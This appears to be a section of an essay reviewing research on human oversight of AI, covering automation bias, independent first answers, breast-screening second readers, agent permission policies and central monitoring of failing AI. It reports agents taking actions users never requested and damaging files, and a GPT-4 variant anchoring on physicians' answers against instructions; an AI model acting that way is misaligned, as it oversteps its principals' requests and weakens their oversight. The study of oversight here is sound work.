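People also switch for good reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms before and after seeing an AI's output and explained any changes. When they changed a rating, they said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

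### What a first answer is still good for

Even if an independent first judgement doesn't improve decisions, the supervisor can't calculate the switch fraction, the weight of advice or relative self-reliance without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the procedure partly because it leaves an audit trail. In the heart-sound trial, the researchers could show that people in the group that answered first had kept their skill but lost confidence in their own judgement. They couldn't show this for the other group because they had no first answers to compare with the final ones.

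Cases take longer when the person goes first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its view with theirs. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 seconds when the physician did. The difference grew from 57 to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. This adds 9% to 15% to a ten-minute case.

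Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group was about nine points ahead. The AI alone had the highest average, 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), but its lead over the physicians who worked with it could also be due to chance. The trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

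Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it did not. An insurer that pastes a handler's answer into a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore get the handler's opinion back. The system should record its answer before it receives the handler's.

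A supervisor could require people to answer before seeing the AI's output on a random tenth of cases. For a handler with 1,000 claims a month, that would yield 100 first answers and, at 90 extra seconds each, take two and a half hours. She would see the AI's output as usual on the other 900 claims, so she could still catch few of its errors there.

### Paying people to think for themselves

In Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), *When Thinking Pays Off*, the starting point is that accepting the AI's answer is free and working out one's own is not. Suppose a reviewer earns a reward for a right answer, pays a penalty for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost if she solves the case herself. Comparing the expected value of both choices, she does best to accept whenever

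AI's accuracy ≥ her accuracy − effort cost ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time when she solves a case herself, the effort costs her €0.30, and she gains €1 for a right answer and loses €1 for a wrong one. She will then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 65% of the time, without making any error of reasoning. The gap between 65% and 80% narrows if cases are easier to solve or more is at stake. A bonus for each case she solves correctly closes the gap if it equals the effort cost divided by her accuracy, which is €0.375.

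Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 blurred pictures. The screen showed the AI's label and confidence, and participants could accept the label or classify the picture themselves. A third earned 6p for every right answer. Another third earned 3p, plus 3p if they had classified the picture themselves. The rest earned 3p, plus 6p if they had classified the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

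| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's label | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed people's clicks far more than their accuracy. With a bonus on every picture, acceptance fell by three quarters, but many people clicked "solve" and then entered the label they had just seen. Some had probably looked at the picture and agreed with the label. Others told the researchers they had clicked "solve" for the money when they already agreed with the AI. An override log would not show this, so a supervisor who paid for independent answers would see independence appear to rise at once.

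Accuracy was one point higher with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report this gain as statistically significant, using tests that give more weight to some participants than others. But the gain is 0.09 of a standard deviation, and two groups of 60 people would often differ by twice that by chance. The gain was larger on pictures where people tend to beat the AI, from 50% to 57%. This is the most promising result in the experiment, but it is also uncertain because the groups were small.

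The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures finished gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An office with a backlog might reasonably decide against such a bonus.

### Explanations and descriptions

Under the effort-cost model, an explanation should help when it makes the AI's answer easier to check, because checking then becomes worthwhile. If following the explanation takes as long as working through the case, people will skip it or treat its presence as a sign of quality. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes this argument. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task unaided.

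When a claims model highlights the policy sentence that excludes a claim, the handler can check it in seconds, which she can't do with a paragraph about why the claim resembles past fraud. At MIT Solve, written rationales made screeners follow the AI more without improving their choices, and the richer displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had much the same effect.

An AI can also describe a case without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed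 unbiased. This is one of the few procedures that have clearly worked against wrong advice, though people may also make less use of a flag when the AI is right.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that AI help people weigh their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. The paper bases the proposal on research into how people decide and doesn't report a trial of it.

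### Readers who can't see the AI's answer

The largest studies of independent second readers come from breast screening. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists in a German programme read each woman's mammograms without seeing the AI's output, and the AI read them separately. Three doctors then met to discuss every case that either radiologist or the AI had flagged.

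Among 15,356 women, the two radiologists together caught 105 cancers and the AI caught 102. All three together caught 115. The AI found ten that both radiologists had missed, and the radiologists found 13 that the AI had missed, including some of an aggressive type. Each could correct the other because neither had copied the other. Adding the AI raised the number of cases sent to the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 and led to 149 more women being called back for further tests. The total number of missed cancers is unknown because the count excludes any that none of the three flagged.

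In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 50,000 women at two London centres, replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's, and had 22 readers settle the cases that now needed a decision. The results were about as good as with two human readers. Total reading time fell by an estimated 40%, even though the number of cases to settle rose by half.

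The women's later records show a harm that few trials can measure. In 93 cases the AI had correctly flagged a woman with cancer and the human readers overruled it. In 80 of those, she was diagnosed only later, after symptoms appeared or at her next screening round. The readers had examined the images and actively disagreed with the AI, and they had some reason to. For 84 of the women, Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the tumour's true position, and in 36 the AI had marked the wrong place. The same process of settling cases also spared about 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall. A hospital that counted overrides as proof of good oversight would have counted the 93 as successes.

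If a second reader has to see the earlier verdict, labelling its source may help. In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked marks made by an AI or by a colleague. They corrected 19% of the errors when they knew who had made the marks and 14% when they didn't. For equally wrong marks, the odds of a correction were about twice as high when the marks came from the AI. Labelling the source takes almost no effort, but even with the label the readers left about four in five errors uncorrected. No group read without marks, so the study can't show how much hiding them would have helped.

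### Evidence in a fixed order

In a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, a forensic examiner first studies the trace from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and writes down its features. She sees the suspect's print only after that, and she has to document any change to her first analysis. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards a more linear approach partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version in which examiners rank all the evidence and start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

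Applied to AI, the procedure would show a claims handler the photographs and the policy first, then the claimant's history, and the model's score last. There is good evidence for the underlying problem, that contextual information can sway people's judgments. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people videos of someone walking down a corridor and asked whether a face matched. People answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence when a statement correctly told them that the face matched. The paper also cites earlier work in which made-up verdicts attributed to a face-recognition system swayed people who had been asked to disregard them.

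They recommend sequential unmasking but did not test it. The closest test with an AI is the heart-sound trial, in which half the participants heard the evidence before they saw the AI's verdict. This order kept the verdict from influencing their first answers, but it did not stop them from abandoning those answers afterwards. The forensic version of sequential unmasking requires the examiner to document such a change. A claims office could likewise require a reason whenever a handler switches to the AI's answer, which would also offset the usual practice of asking for reasons only when people reject it.

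### Fewer approvals

Users of Claude Code reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which suggests asking for their approval less often and on larger matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports the idea with a model in which each request tires the reviewer a little. The safest policy in the model is to send her only some of the risky actions, because reviewing the rest would use up attention she needs for the worst ones. The paper involved no human reviewers.

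A trial with people had a less welcome result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another had a model review the actions, and the last set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

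The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but total time did not reliably fall once the time spent writing the rules was included. More unrequested actions also went ahead, about 60% in the group with rules compared with about 40% when people judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them one at a time. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the trial can't show which feature made people more lenient.

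The trial reduced the number of requests without making each one more consequential, so it doesn't test plan-level approval. It does show that having fewer requests doesn't necessarily make people review them more closely. The content of each request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a short command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does.

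In three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who checked an agent's finished work from a log of its steps missed small errors with large consequences. A company that replaces 50 small approvals with one large one therefore needs to make the material for that approval readable.

### Breaks, rotation and caseload limits

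Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and sharing long or risky tasks between several reviewers. These proposals are plausible because attention fades quickly when little happens, but they rest on argument and on research about fatigue. The advice to drop productivity targets that reward quick approval has the same basis, although it follows directly from the effort-cost model.

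Workshops give some idea of what an excessive caseload feels like. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark badly. Nobody measured which approach caught more errors.

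An insurer could test a lower daily limit on claims fairly simply. It could randomly assign half its handlers a limit of, say, 30 claims a day instead of 50, plant the same errors in both groups' work and compare the share each group catches after a month. It could test breaks and rotation in the same way. The lower limit would be expensive because the office would need two thirds more handlers for the same number of claims, so the insurer would have good reason to test it first.

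### Monitoring the AI centrally

Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect a failing AI, because they see thousands of outputs and can track shifts in them. Their trial did not test this, but its materials show that the choice of what to track matters. The simplest check is to track how often the AI calls a recording abnormal. That rate barely changed across the four blocks (6, 7, 6 and 5 recordings out of 10), even though the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

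A monitor needs something independent of the AI to compare it with, such as the first answers doctors give before they see the AI's. Suppose these first answers are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's. They will differ from the AI's answers in 26% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, in 44% at 60%, in 50% at 50% and in 80% at zero. A hospital that pooled the first answers of 24 doctors, ten recordings each, would see the rise in disagreement by the second block, while most of the doctors were still blaming themselves. Rising disagreement doesn't show which side has got worse, but 24 doctors are unlikely to get worse in the same week, and a few recordings with known answers would show whether the AI had.

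The reviewers would still have to catch isolated errors, because central monitoring detects broken systems but could easily miss a single bleed that a working system overlooks.

### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to define successful oversight. Either the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. Three of the trials allow the comparison.

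| | AI alone | Together | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than people alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, first block | 90% | 81% | No | Yes |
| Heart sounds, last block | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |
| Written cases, AI first | 87% | 85% | No | Yes |
| Written cases, physician first | 87% | 82% | No | Yes |
| German breast screening | 102 cancers | 115 cancers | Yes | Yes |

In the heart-sound trial, the same doctors used the same procedure throughout, but whether they helped depended on whether the AI was working. While it worked, they made the results worse, and a hospital that cared only about beating the AI would have removed them. In the last block, every answer would have been wrong without them.

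Anything that makes doctors follow the AI more closely brings them nearer to its 90% accuracy when it works well, but also makes its failures more damaging. On the trial's figures, doctors who always copied the AI would gain about nine percentage points when it worked well and lose 58 when it failed completely. Copying would produce more right answers overall unless more than about 13% of cases fell in periods of total failure. A hospital may still reject copying, because the wrong answers would be concentrated in those periods and nobody would be looking for them.

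In normal operation, a supervisor can learn more about whether people are still deciding by testing whether they beat the AI than by testing whether they do no worse than a person alone. A reviewer who copies a good AI does better than she would alone, so she passes the test against a person alone for as long as the AI works. She can't pass the test against the AI, because copying only equals its performance. Beating the AI is a useful test only in normal operation, because a single right answer is enough to beat an AI that is always wrong.

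The German screening programme met both standards but took more staff time. It held about 86 additional case discussions, each with three doctors, for every extra cancer it found. That may be worthwhile for detecting cancer, but an insurer that had two handlers read every claim without the AI, and called a meeting whenever anyone disagreed, would probably spend more on checking than the errors cost it. It could reserve the procedure for its largest claims and a random sample of the rest.
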